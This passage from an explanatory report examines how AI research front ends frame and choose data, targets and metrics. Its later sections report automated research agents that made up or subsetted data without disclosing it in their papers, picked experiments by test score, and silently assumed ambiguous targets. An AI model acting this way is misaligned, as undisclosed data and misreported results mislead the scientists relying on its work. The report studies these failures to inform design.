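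Titles also became more alike. In 2022, 20% of papers on CDC WONDER, a US public-health database, had the word "trends" in the title, and by 2025, 69% did. However, the team inferred the role of AI from the dates. Some of the 11,577 extra papers may be sound, and a dataset can become popular because it is good.

### Has science as a whole become narrower?

Research could remain varied elsewhere despite a surge of papers on nine data sources. The best-known evidence of a wider effect comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which they later updated for publication in *Nature*. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model trained to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and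 it labelled 310,957 papers (0.75%) as doing so. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts (F1 score of 0.875).

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of the gap in output is probably due to differences between the scientists who take up AI and those who don't. Among scientists with similar early records, those who adopted AI in the third year of their careers were publishing only 9.61% more by year ten than those who never adopted it.

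To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that converts each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field and calculated, for each batch,

knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, c is the average position of the batch, and the bars denote the distance between them. After 1,000 repetitions, the median extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller. Their extent was smaller in all six disciplines and in over 70% of more than 200 subfields.

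Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but they compared AI papers with other papers rather than science before and after AI. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad literature narrows it only if they displace other work. Papers chosen for their similar methods may also lie closer together partly because their abstracts share technical vocabulary.

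The study's explanation for the pattern, that researchers use AI more where data is available, is more useful for judging front ends. Across topics, funding and earlier citation rates had almost no relation to how much researchers used AI. Data availability correlated with AI use at 0.24 before 2015, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since. Hao and colleagues compare this to searching under a lamp post, where the light is good. They measured data availability by how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appeared in a topic's titles and abstracts. AI papers tend to use those words anyway, which could inflate the correlation.

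Most of the study covers older tools, such as software that classifies medical images. A separate check on 4.8 million papers from 2023 onwards gave consistent results, though the team calls these preliminary. The method also misses AI use not mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. A biologist who asked a chatbot for a research question and let it write an ordinary regression could therefore count as a non-user.

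Two later studies looked for a change after 2022 and got a different result. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured variety by how little the words and technical terms of two papers overlapped, averaged over many pairs. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but that decline began long before ChatGPT and may have slowed since 2021. In the health and life sciences it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data sharing and authors' roles.

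This is good evidence against a general collapse in variety, but weaker evidence about whether researchers are crowding onto particular questions. Two papers picked at random from a whole discipline have almost nothing in common, so several hundred near-copies among hundreds of thousands of papers would barely change the average similarity between papers.

Zheng and colleagues followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine, and found that the average number of fields in which an author published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%, well above what the earlier trend predicted. Papers also became more evenly spread across some 3,000 topics in the major fields. Authors whose writing showed more signs of AI help already worked across a broader range before 2023, and the gap grew afterwards. Zheng and colleagues do not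 claim that language models caused these changes.

Their measure of exploration would also count behaviour that worries Maupin and colleagues, who describe "epistemic trespassing", in which researchers use a language model and an open dataset to publish in a field they barely know. A surgeon who writes a formulaic paper on vitamin D and depression has entered a new field by any bibliometric count, even if the paper only adds to three others that handled the same question badly.

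How scientists use AI may matter more than whether they use it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on measures of novelty and citations, but the pattern varied with the type of use. Papers that adapted AI to their field's own problems tended to study especially novel subjects. A front end that applies the same standard procedure to any data it receives seems further from that kind of work, although a scientist could still use one to do it.

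### Could more papers mean slower progress?

In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could harm science even if it helps every scientist who uses it. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by available measures, stayed constant or slowed. For example, scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades rated the recent ones about as important as the older ones, even though funding and staff had grown enormously.

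Narayanan and Kapoor think the growth in papers may be part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so as the number rises, they rely more on famous work and are more likely to miss unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward people for the number of papers they publish, so a safe question that yields three papers is better for a career than a risky one that might yield none. If AI makes papers easier to produce without changing how scientists read or are promoted, both pressures get worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

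They also worry that accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth predicted planetary motion very well, because they could always add another small circle to the model. They would never have learned from a better fit that the Sun was at the centre. A front end that searches for the highest score could likewise improve a field's predictions while nobody questions the theory.

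The premise is disputable because nobody has a good measure of progress. One popular index treats a paper as disruptive if later work cites it without citing the earlier work it built on. But citation habits have changed over the decades, and the index rates AlphaFold, the protein-structure system behind a Nobel Prize, as not disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge these flaws and rely on the agreement between several imperfect measures.

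A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay objected that people who predict a century of progress in a decade are talking about future AI, while the essay is about systems much like the language models of July 2025. This is a fair reply to some of the argument. A system that could devise and test new theories would resolve the worry about astronomy, and better models should make fewer coding errors. The objection is a weaker reply to the point about attention, because a more capable system can also produce more papers for the same number of readers. Narayanan and Kapoor see one hopeful possibility, which is that universities may have to stop counting papers if they become easy enough to produce.

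Some publishers have already restricted studies of the questions that are easiest to generate. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based solely on NHANES without additional research. Other journals ask authors to explain why they chose their question and data, but *Beyond "Epidemiological Alchemy" in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that a language model can write those explanations too. The same article suggests that datasets which require an application, such as UK Biobank, encourage more thoughtful studies. The counts by Spick and colleagues give this suggestion little support. From 2022 to 2025, the number of papers on UK Biobank grew 2.3-fold, while the number on NHANES, which anyone can download, grew 2.4-fold.

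## Does the system turn the research question into the right prediction task?

Once a scientist has settled on a question, the system has to frame it as a task that a program can carry out. The framing can fail because the target doesn't measure what the researcher cares about, the researcher needs something other than a prediction, or the data don't contain the answer. These errors are older than language models, and experienced people made them in the two medical cases below.

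### A target that measures the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of risk scores qualified automatically for the hospital's programme.

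The developers wanted to predict who would need care. Insurance records have no column for need, so the developers trained the software to predict what each patient's care would cost over the following year. This was reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programme partly aims to save money. The predictions were also accurate for both Black and White patients, who went on to cost about the same when they had the same score.

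Cost was a flawed measure of need because it also reflects the care people receive. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport and jobs, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions may all contribute. So although the software did not use race as an input, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

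To estimate the effect on selection, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no model could predict perfectly. In a more practical experiment, the team trained three new models that differed only in their target, and looked at the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

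| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

(The team trained these models on the hospital's own data, so the 14.1% isn't directly comparable with the commercial tool's 17.7%.)

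Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on. A developer who judged the first model by how well it predicted cost would have had no reason to change it, because a test score measures how well predictions match the target, not whether the target is the right one. Human review did little to correct the error either. Doctors could consider patients with lower scores for the programme, but 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

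The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the bias fell by 84%.

### A prediction in place of a causal answer

A research question can call for a description, a prediction, an explanation or an estimate of an action's effect. The same hospital records may be enough for one of these purposes but useless for another.

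| Kind of question | Example about pneumonia | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What share of these patients died? | A count |
| Prediction | Which new patients will die if doctors treat them as usual? | Similar past patients who received similar care |
| Explanation | Why do fewer patients with asthma die? | Knowledge of what happened to those patients, including their treatment |
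| Effect of an action | Would this patient be more likely to die at home than in hospital? | A fair comparison between similar patients who went home and who stayed |

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that confused the second kind of question with the fourth. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate program produced rules that people could read, and one of them linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

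The researchers showed this rule to the project's doctors. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

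Statisticians call the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate the estimand. The model's estimand was

P(death | patient's records), under the care that such patients usually received.

A doctor who is deciding whether to admit someone needs a different one:

P(death | patient's records, sent home) − P(death | patient's records, admitted).

Patients with asthma were probably at high risk without treatment, so hospitals treated them, which made their recorded risk low. A hospital that used the low predicted risk to send them home would have withdrawn the treatment that kept it low. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this. If hospitals almost never sent patients with asthma home, their records contain almost no examples of what happens when they do.

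The project's researchers knew how to correct the asthma rule but still kept the neural networks out of the planned clinical trial. They couldn't see inside the networks and worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted, since pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It was slightly more accurate than the models they compared it with, and it learned the same asthma pattern. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which the team suspected had a similar cause.

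A test set can't reveal this problem, because doctors treated the test patients the same way as the training patients. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that a model scores better on the test set if it learns such patterns. He considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. The asthma pattern helps an insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care. The right prediction task therefore depends on how someone plans to use the prediction, which the dataset doesn't record.

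The care programmes in the cost example have a similar problem. Health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, which depends on the programme's effect on each patient. They assumed the sickest patients would benefit most, which turned the question into a prediction problem. Replacing cost with a better measure of illness removes most of the racial bias but still relies on that assumption.

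### A question the data cannot answer

Some questions need data that the researcher hasn't supplied. For *LEAP*, Hu, Peters and Kang (2024) collected 120 questions from social-science research, along with the posts, documents or videos each was about. They classed 33 as vague. Some lacked context, some used informal phrases, such as "get out of hand" to describe a conversation, and others needed information that the data didn't contain. One question was whether public mood correlates with or even predicts economic indicators, but the dataset consisted only of tweets.

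Hu and colleagues built LEAP, a front end that uses a 2023 version of GPT-4. Before analysing any data, LEAP checks whether the available tools can add the necessary labels to it, and whether a fixed series of database operations could then answer the question. If either check fails, LEAP stops and suggests other questions. They report a 96% success rate on vague questions.

Stopping is much better than inventing an answer, but the replacement the system suggests can be a different question. For the question about mood and the economy, the example replacement is to compute the distribution of emotions in the posts. The program can do that, but the result would only describe the posts, not how mood relates to the economy. An economist would see this at once and could find the missing statistics. Someone less sure of what they wanted might accept the substitute, particularly if the software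 presented it as a clearer version of their question.

### Why a front end could repeat these errors

A front end typically works from a request and some data files, which may not include information about how the data arose. In the pneumonia dataset, none of the 46 inputs recorded whether the patient went to intensive care, so the explanation for the asthma rule had to come from doctors. The dataset also listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of the patients, apparently because whoever prepared it used zero to mean that the heart rate was normal or had not been measured. An agent could easily work out that the zeros were not real heart rates, but it would have to guess what they meant.

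The cost example is harder because nothing in the data looks wrong. An insurance dataset has a complete numerical column for cost but none for need. Cost would therefore be the most convenient target for the software, as it was for the original developers.

Language models can also fill gaps in the documentation with false statements. Shih, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) found this while building a tool that explains data-science code, described in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Domain Expert Inclusion*. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, tended to make incorrect claims about a dataset, such as which columns it had, based only on the dataset's name. They had to instruct the model not to guess. Current agents can open the file and read the columns, so this mistake should be less common, but they still can't learn from the columns which patients the hospital treated differently.

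### How agents handle an unclear target

These reasons to expect errors are weaker than evidence that agents make them. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues at the drug company Novo Nordisk tested part of the problem directly. They took prediction tasks with clear instructions and removed one essential piece of information from each, hiding the target in 51 tasks and the metric in 61 others. They define a task as ambiguous if the request and the data together allow more than one reasonable framing. An agent should ask a question if a task is ambiguous and otherwise proceed without asking.

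One of the tasks was to predict how many bicycles people would rent each hour. The researchers renamed the column with the number of rentals "val_1" and added a false target called "val_2". They replaced the names of the other columns with codes, and changed the instructions from predicting the count to predicting the "value". To make the false target plausible, they gave it the same set of values as the true one, but assigned them to rows according to other columns in the data. They then added noise until a standard model could predict both targets about equally well, although a noticeable gap remained in seven of the 51 tasks. People and language models checked that each altered task was ambiguous.

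Five models attempted every task in three versions: the original, an ambiguous version, and the same ambiguous version with permission to ask one question before modelling. A score of 0 means no improvement on a simple baseline, and a score of 1 means matching the best known result.

| Model | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, one question allowed | Score, original task | Score, no question | Score, one question allowed |
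|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The high error rates in the first column mostly follow from the design, since anyone choosing between two equally plausible target columns would be wrong about half the time. What the agents told the user is more informative. They could have said that they had assumed one target and would change it on request, but no model did this in more than 4% of its final answers.

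Stoisser and colleagues call these failures silent, which is slightly too strong. For four of the five models, at least half of the final answers stated which choice the agent had made, so an attentive user had some chance of catching a mistake. For Claude Haiku 4.5, only 12% did. The agents' working notes and code also show that some had identified the problem. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned the missing target in 64% of its runs but never invited the user to correct its choice. In the bicycle task, it guessed that the two columns were rentals by casual and registered customers and predicted their sum. Its score fell from 0.94 to 0.69.

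Runs with the right target scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on average, while runs with the wrong target scored between 0.13 and 0.17. The researchers could see this difference only because they had the correct answers. The agent's own validation score would do little to reveal the mistake, because the wrong target was usually about as predictable as the right one.

Hiding the metric caused a smaller drop, of 0.04 to 0.09. No model explicitly mentioned the missing metric in its working notes or invited a correction. In one task, predicting whether people who asked strangers online for a free pizza would get one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted only zeros and ones. The hidden metric, AUROC, depends on ranking the requests by probability. Haiku's score fell from 0.59 to 0.34 when the metric was hidden, and rose to 0.61 when it could ask questions.

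### Does asking a question first help?

Letting the system ask one question recovered much of the lost performance, as the table shows. The conditions were favourable, though, because another language model with access to the correct answer replied truthfully every time. A real researcher may not know which metric is suitable, and may misunderstand the question. But in a real conversation, the system could ask more than one question and use more than the 50 words allowed here.

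Getting the agents to ask only when they needed to was harder. When the instructions simply allowed a question, the models asked one in 94–100% of the tasks with a hidden target, but also in 51–100% of the original tasks, which already stated the target. Most of these unnecessary questions were about style, repeated what the instructions said, or requested help outside the scope of the exercise. Stoisser and colleagues then told the models to ask only if they couldn't solve the task from the information provided, and warned them of a penalty for unnecessary questions. The next table shows how often each model asked under these stricter instructions.

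| Model | Target hidden | Target stated | Metric hidden | Metric stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 2% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 51% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came fairly close to the ideal, so current methods can probably solve the problem. But GPT-5.4, which the researchers also class as a frontier model, asked about only a third of the hidden targets and none of the hidden metrics. A designer can't assume that a stronger model will ask, or that one set of instructions will work for every model. Most scientists would presumably rather get an unnecessary question than a model that predicts the wrong thing, but after several questions about formatting they may stop reading carefully.

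What the agent asks also matters. Asking "Which column is the target?" would have solved the bicycle task but would not have helped with the care programme, because the developers would have answered "cost". Rahman and colleagues recommend that agents also ask about goals. For example, if a user requests an analysis of sales trends, the agent could ask whether they want to find areas for growth or diagnose a recent fall. In the pneumonia case, the agent could ask what the hospital plans to do with the prediction. The reply, "decide whom to send home", would show that the researcher needs to know the effect of an action. DDAP already asks about goals in its first stage.

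Ambig-DS is weak evidence about whether agents frame research well. Its 112 tasks all started as well-defined prediction problems, and it covers none of the models released since May 2026. It tests whether an agent responds to a gap in its instructions, but the cost example had no such gap. One column seemed the obvious choice, and it was a poor proxy. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent would mistake a causal question for a prediction question.

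### Could the model frame the task better than a novice?

An imperfect front end can still be useful. A scientist who is new to machine learning may never have heard of proxies or estimands, and would probably make some of these mistakes alone. Even the developers of the commercial tool, who were specialists, chose cost as their measure of medical need, as did much of their industry. The published accounts of the cost and asthma cases are well known, so they were very likely in a current language model's training data. If a user asked whether cost is a good measure of medical need, the model could probably list the objections.

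Ambig-DS can't settle this argument because it included no human participants. The researchers also put the models at a disadvantage by replacing meaningful column names with codes, which removed the clues that would let a model use its general knowledge. The bicycle task would have been trivial with the original names.

An agent with relevant knowledge may still not use it unprompted. Gemini 3 Flash often recorded that the target was missing, then continued without asking the user to confirm its choice. Similarly, a model that can explain the problem with using cost as the target when asked about it might still train on cost when asked only for a list of high-need patients.

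The comparison with a novice also leaves out what the novice knows. A doctor who has never trained a model may know that her hospital sends every patient with asthma to intensive care, or that its staff enter a zero when a measurement is normal. A language model may have general information about such practices, but it can't have information about whether this hospital follows them unless the doctor or the documentation provides it. The doctor may not realise that the information matters until somebody asks.

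## Which data, models and metrics does the system choose when left alone?

Even when a researcher has stated the right target, the front end still makes many choices, such as which datasets to test on, which metric to report and which of several finished models to present. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether automated research systems choose whatever makes their results look better, as a person might be tempted to do.

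The study covered two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a description of a research task, run experiments and write a paper about them. A paper by The AI Scientist v2 has passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Both systems ran on their default language models, except that The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic was withdrawing.

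### An invented task

Luo and colleagues invented a task that, as far as they knew, appeared nowhere on the internet, because results on a public dataset would have been hard to interpret. Language models have probably seen the well-known datasets and the papers about them during training (a problem called contamination), so a high score could come from memory. A system might also pick an easy dataset just because it is popular.

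Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule sets several conditions, and a row is accepted only if it meets all of them. For example, the row might need exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The system has to write a program that learns the rule from labelled rows. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they controlled each dataset's difficulty and knew the best score to expect from a program that didn't cheat.

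### Choosing the datasets

The first experiment used 20 synthetic datasets at five levels of difficulty. The harder ones had more complex rules, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. Each dataset had a meaningless five-letter name and an invented "best earlier score", which was higher for easier datasets, and the list was shuffled for every run. The system had to pick four datasets. The instructions asked for a method that worked across different levels of complexity, so a sensible choice would have included both easy and hard datasets.

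Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four on the list. A random choice would produce that set about one time in 4,845. When the researchers removed the earlier scores from the prompt, Agent Laboratory still chose the first four 79.6% of the time. The list was in random order, so choosing the first four favoured neither easy nor hard datasets.

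The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, chose fairly evenly among the datasets when it didn't have the earlier scores, but picked the easiest ones almost half the time when it did.

| Difficulty of chosen dataset | Earlier scores shown | Earlier scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

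These figures come only from the research plans that named any datasets (308 of 1,000 without the scores and 350 of 1,000 with them), although the prompt had asked for four datasets.

It isn't clear that the system was trying to make its task easier. The instructions told it to improve on the earlier scores, and a high earlier score leaves less room for improvement. It may just have favoured high numbers. The instructions also asked it to explain how its choice suited its "algorithm's strengths", which more or less invites a favourable selection. Once the scores were removed, the prompt contained only coded names to choose by, so taking the first four was no worse than any other guess. However, Agent Laboratory also had instructions for loading the files and could have looked inside them.

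Still, a scientist's prompt can easily contain the same cues. If the sepsis researcher listed five hospital databases and asked the system to test on two, the order of the list might determine which hospitals the finding was about.

### Looking at the test answers

A program can get a high score by using the test labels. To detect this, Luo and colleagues reversed the labels of a random 20% or 30% of the rows in the validation and test sets and, in half of the runs, in the training set too. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on the reversed rows, so its expected score would be 80% or 70%. A score well above that would suggest that the program had used the test labels.

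Neither system appeared to peek in any of its 20 runs. Agent Laboratory once scored 71%, above the ceiling of 70%, but its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run it invented a dataset, apparently to save time. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned this. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five runs, with three scores of 100% and one of 97.5%. In those runs it had also used part of the data or made up new data, and its papers did not always mention this. Made-up data need not contain any reversed labels, which would explain how a perfect score was possible.

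For a hospital researcher, undisclosed synthetic data could be worse than a leak, because the reported accuracy would not describe any real patients.

The ceiling test detects peeking only when the score ends up above the ceiling. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored between 49% and 54% on a task where guessing gives 50%. If a leak had raised a score like that to 65%, the test would have missed it. The result is good evidence that these systems don't routinely train on the test set, but weaker evidence that they never leak information in smaller ways.

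### Choosing the metric

For the third experiment the researchers needed two metrics that were equally reasonable but could disagree. They defined shape-weighted accuracy as

SWA = Σ sᵢ × correctᵢ ÷ Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, and correctᵢ is 1 if the program classified the row correctly and 0 if it didn't, so rows with more shapes count for more. Colour-weighted accuracy uses the number of different colours instead. In one version of the test, the researchers mislabelled 30% of the rows that contained all four shapes, which lowered the shape-weighted score most. In the other, they mislabelled 30% of the rows that contained all four colours, which lowered the colour-weighted score most. In this second version, a simple test program scored 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by colour, so a system that chose its metric to make its results look better would report only the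 shape-weighted score.

Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the metrics. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, all 20 runs reported only that metric, even though it was the less flattering one in half of them. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, 17 runs reported both metrics and three reported only shape-weighted accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy was the more flattering metric in those three runs, but that is too few to show a pattern.

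The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and only the shape-weighted one in 2 runs. In the other 16, it reported neither and used the F1 score, the training loss or a measure of its own. The request for metrics "like" these two was slightly ambiguous, but the instructions also required final results on the metrics provided.

So Luo and colleagues found choices that were arbitrary rather than dishonest, but arbitrary choices can still change a finding. In the sepsis comparison described earlier, one model gave fewer false alarms and the other gave earlier warnings, so a system that reported whichever metric the prompt listed first could change which model seemed better.

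### Choosing which result to report

Both systems run several experiments and then use a scoring step to decide which one to develop further or report. That step has access to the test results, although the test set should play no part in the choice. Choosing by test score is a form of post-hoc selection, and it inflates the reported accuracy even if nobody intends it.

To find out whether the test results affected the choice, the researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects per system. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then swapped only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and the candidate with the worst had the best. A scoring step that ignored the test results would have made the same choices as before.

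| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate before the swap, but chose it about half the time afterwards. The swapped candidates should have made any reviewer suspicious, because they did badly in training and validation but extremely well on the test set. In ordinary projects the three scores usually agree, so the systems would often pick the same experiment with or without the test results. But the experiment shows that they will follow the test score when it conflicts with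 all the other evidence, and that an implausibly good test result can lead them to choose a candidate they should distrust.

### Can a reader tell from the paper?

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, another language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand. The auditor read either the finished paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of what the system did at each step.

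| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. This makes sense, because a paper that reports one experiment contains no evidence of the four that the system discarded. A human expert might notice more, but wouldn't have that evidence either.

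Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would be faulty. The comparison also added the logs and code at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Access to both clearly helps, but a scientist would still need to check this auditor's verdict before relying on it.

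The study covers two systems from 2025 and one kind of machine-learning task. Luo and colleagues urge caution about applying its findings to other systems, and they did not rerun the experiments with other language models.

### When a language model labels the data

To study texts such as speeches, medical notes or survey answers, a pipeline often uses a language model to label each text, and then analyses the labels. This adds two choices, the labelling model and its prompt. If the front end makes them, the researcher may not see which model and prompt it used.

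Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to a false conclusion in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies that already had trusted labels, mostly from people, and formed 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One example is whether the manifestos of Britain's Conservative Party contain a larger share of economically right-wing sentences than Labour's. They had 18 language models label the texts, using five to seven reasonable prompts for each task and producing 13 million labels.

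For every hypothesis they ran a logistic regression,

logit P(y = 1) = α + βx

where y records whether a text has the label, x records which group it belongs to, and β measures the difference between the groups. They ran it once with the trusted labels and once with each set of labels from a language model. They counted the second result as wrong if it showed a significant difference that the trusted labels did not, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction. The overall risk is

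(false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) ÷ 2

The first rate applies to hypotheses with no real difference, and the other two apply to hypotheses with a real difference. The formula halves the sum to give both kinds of hypothesis equal weight.

| Labelling model | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
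| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Even GPT-4o, which had the lowest risk of the 18 models, led to a wrong conclusion almost a third of the time. When it found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the difference's size was off by 40% on average. The risk also varied by task, from as low as 5% for recognising humour to above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology.

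Accurate labels reduced the risk of false conclusions but did not remove it. In one task, classifying tweets as relevant or irrelevant to a topic, labels with an F1 score of 0.96 still led to false conclusions 16% of the time. This can happen when errors are concentrated in one group. For example, a model might wrongly label neutral sentences about business as right-wing. If one party writes more of these sentences than the other, the analysis could show a difference between the parties that doesn't exist, even if nearly every label is correct.

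Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. When the trusted labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one for 94.4% of the hypotheses. When the labels showed a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models, someone could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%. An agent could reach a false finding in the same way, without any intent to mislead, if it tried several prompts and kept the one that gave the clearest result.

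The way Baumann and colleagues count errors makes some of them look worse than they are. They treat a result just below the usual 5% significance threshold and one just above it as opposite conclusions, even though the two are practically the same. Error rates peaked near the threshold, at close to 70%, but stayed high further away from it, so borderline cases don't explain the whole problem. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so results might be worse on a real dataset that still includes ambiguous texts.

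It is also hard to predict which conclusions will be wrong. The team found that the task, the labelling accuracy, the model, the type of prompt and the closeness to the threshold together explained only 15% of the variation, and that the type of prompt explained almost none of it.

A small number of human labels gave better protection against false positives. An analysis of 100 texts labelled only by people had a false-positive rate of around 10%. However, such a small sample will miss many real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk was about 20%. Statistical corrections that combine human and machine labels also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

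The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably label more accurately. But the gains shrank as models grew. Increasing Llama from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the risk by almost 14 points, while increasing it from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5. A front end may not pick the best labelling model, since a smaller one is cheaper to run on 100,000 texts.

### Do default choices follow popularity?

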